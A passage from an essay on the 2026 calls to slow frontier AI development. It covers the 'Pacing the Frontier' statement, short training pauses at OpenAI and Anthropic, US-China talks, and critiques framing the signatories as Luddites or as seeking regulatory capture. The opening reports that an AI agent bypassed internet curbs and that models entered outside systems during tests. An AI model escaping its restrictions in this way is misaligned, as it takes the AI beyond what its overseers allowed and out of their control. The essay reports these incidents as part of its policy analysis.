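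Altman said the breach was the first he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company stopped training aimed at deployment for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) says the company announced a wider pause after another incident in September. Anthropic, whose models had also entered outside systems during tests, reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

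These pauses weaken the claim that a company cannot realistically stop. However, they were short, and each company chose its own terms. Outsiders had no independent way to check how much work had stopped, so a rival could not have relied on the pauses when deciding whether to stop too.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, and Willison (2026) gives 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anca Dragan, who co-wrote the off-switch paper and now heads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

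*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints most of the letter. The signatories worried that AI that automates AI research might gain abilities faster than people could understand or control them. They wrote that competitive pressure keeps any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow frontier AI development as a whole. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

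This request is much smaller than FLI's in 2023. As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, the statement does not call for a stop or a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many signatories do not want one. They want to be able to slow down later, which resembles Winter and Bullock's proposal to prepare before restricting.

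Most of Thierer's objections do not apply to building verification methods, since doing so neither requires China to stop anything nor creates a world government. It would also test his claim that control of computing is unworkable. A critic could still say that governments tend to use the tools they have, and that once they have a way to slow AI development, people will demand that they use it.

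Some signatories went further than the text they signed. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction" and said that people must coordinate to slow the race if they are to survive. In its statement, which thezvi also reprints, OpenAI says only that AI development may one day accelerate so much that the world will need to slow it. The 1,300 signatories may not all want the same law.

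In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for its rivals. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman promised to match the commitment. Evaluators inside a company could see whether it had stopped a training run, so this step would begin to fill the gap that the summer's pauses had exposed.

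In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the main sponsors of three state AI safety laws also called on the companies to work together until safety had caught up. They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, which suggests they did not think their own laws were enough.

### Washington and Beijing

The White House disagreed. The Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) reports the promise the president made at the end of September. Days earlier, he had said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

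His administration had already delayed several models. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to postpone the full release of another after officials examined its abilities. The government did this with few published rules. These measures delayed releases rather than training, but they subjected companies to unpredictable controls while the president was rejecting a plan for controlling AI development.

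The usual reason for refusing to slow down is the fear among American companies and officials that a pause by the United States alone would give China the lead. Axios notes that openly available Chinese models are catching up. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that in late September, after a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. The governments planned another exchange by November.

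The incident channel is close to what Thierer recommended in 2023, when he called constant communication the most important step. But by early October neither government had agreed to slow AI development. His prediction that the great powers would keep building has held up well, and they have also talked, as he hoped.

### Can the builders be Luddites?

The think tanks have said little about these events. ITIF's statement against the Sanders and Casar bill, which would ban superintelligence, comes closest to a response. R Street, the Abundance Institute, the Cato Institute and AEI do not appear to have published a detailed answer to the July statement, Amodei's essay or the training pauses. That is no reason to assume they have changed their minds.

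The word "Luddite" is harder to apply to the people who signed in July, since they build AI systems and profit from them, and most of them went back to work the next day. But people who build a technology can still want to hold it back. If ITIF's definition is about conduct, a chief scientist who asked for a ban on new models would meet it as easily as a novelist would. The July signatories fall outside it because they asked for a way to slow development later.

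The croppers of Yorkshire attacked a machine that did their own job, and the July statement is similarly about machines that do its signatories' job, AI research. But many of the signatories own shares that would rise if the automation succeeded, and they gave loss of control as their reason, not loss of wages. Both facts are evidence against the suspicion that they are protecting their trade. The resemblance to the croppers tells us little about whether the signatories are right.

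### Who gains from a slowdown?

Critics can drop the word "Luddite" and make the stronger accusation that the leading companies want to slow their rivals. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the July statement. A company with a popular product can keep selling it during a pause and save the cost of training the next one. It may also hope new rules will keep small competitors out.

There is some evidence for this suspicion. That summer, other technology companies signed a letter defending open models, which Willison notes Anthropic did not sign. Three days later, Anthropic published its own position, in which Amodei asked for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the practice of training one model on the answers of another. A crackdown would protect Anthropic's business, and would also protect the public if the copied models were dangerous. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic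 had never advocated a ban on open models.

Whether leading companies gain from a slowdown depends on the kind of slowdown. Suppose the best model scores 100 on some scale, a rival's model scores 80, and each company normally improves its model by 20 points a year. A one-year ceiling at 100 stops the leader and lets the rival catch up. A one-year freeze on all training keeps the leader 20 points ahead.

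The 2023 letter proposed capping AI development at the level of GPT-4. The cap would have held back OpenAI, which did not support it, and helped companies that were behind. Musk, who stood to gain, signed the letter in the same month that he registered his own AI company, xAI. The charge of self-interest was therefore plausible in 2023 against a challenger like Musk, but not against OpenAI, the incumbent.

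In 2026 the leading companies themselves were asking for a way to slow down, which strengthens the charge of regulatory capture. But the July statement does not specify a ceiling or a freeze. Its signatories included employees of smaller developers, such as Thinking Machines, and the companies involved compete fiercely. A slowdown could also cost the leading companies a great deal. Axios estimates that about 40 percent of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, and a company that has spent billions on data centres needs to use them. The government's delays that year fell mainly on the leading companies, which does not suggest that they had captured their regulator.

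Legislators should be wary of letting competitors agree among themselves on the pace of AI development. Antitrust law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less, because such agreements tend to raise prices and protect the companies that make them. If slowing development is necessary, outsiders should decide when the slowdown starts and ends. A ceiling would give the leading companies less to gain than a freeze, and a company that supports a slowdown only when it preserves its lead would then have to argue against the ceiling in public.
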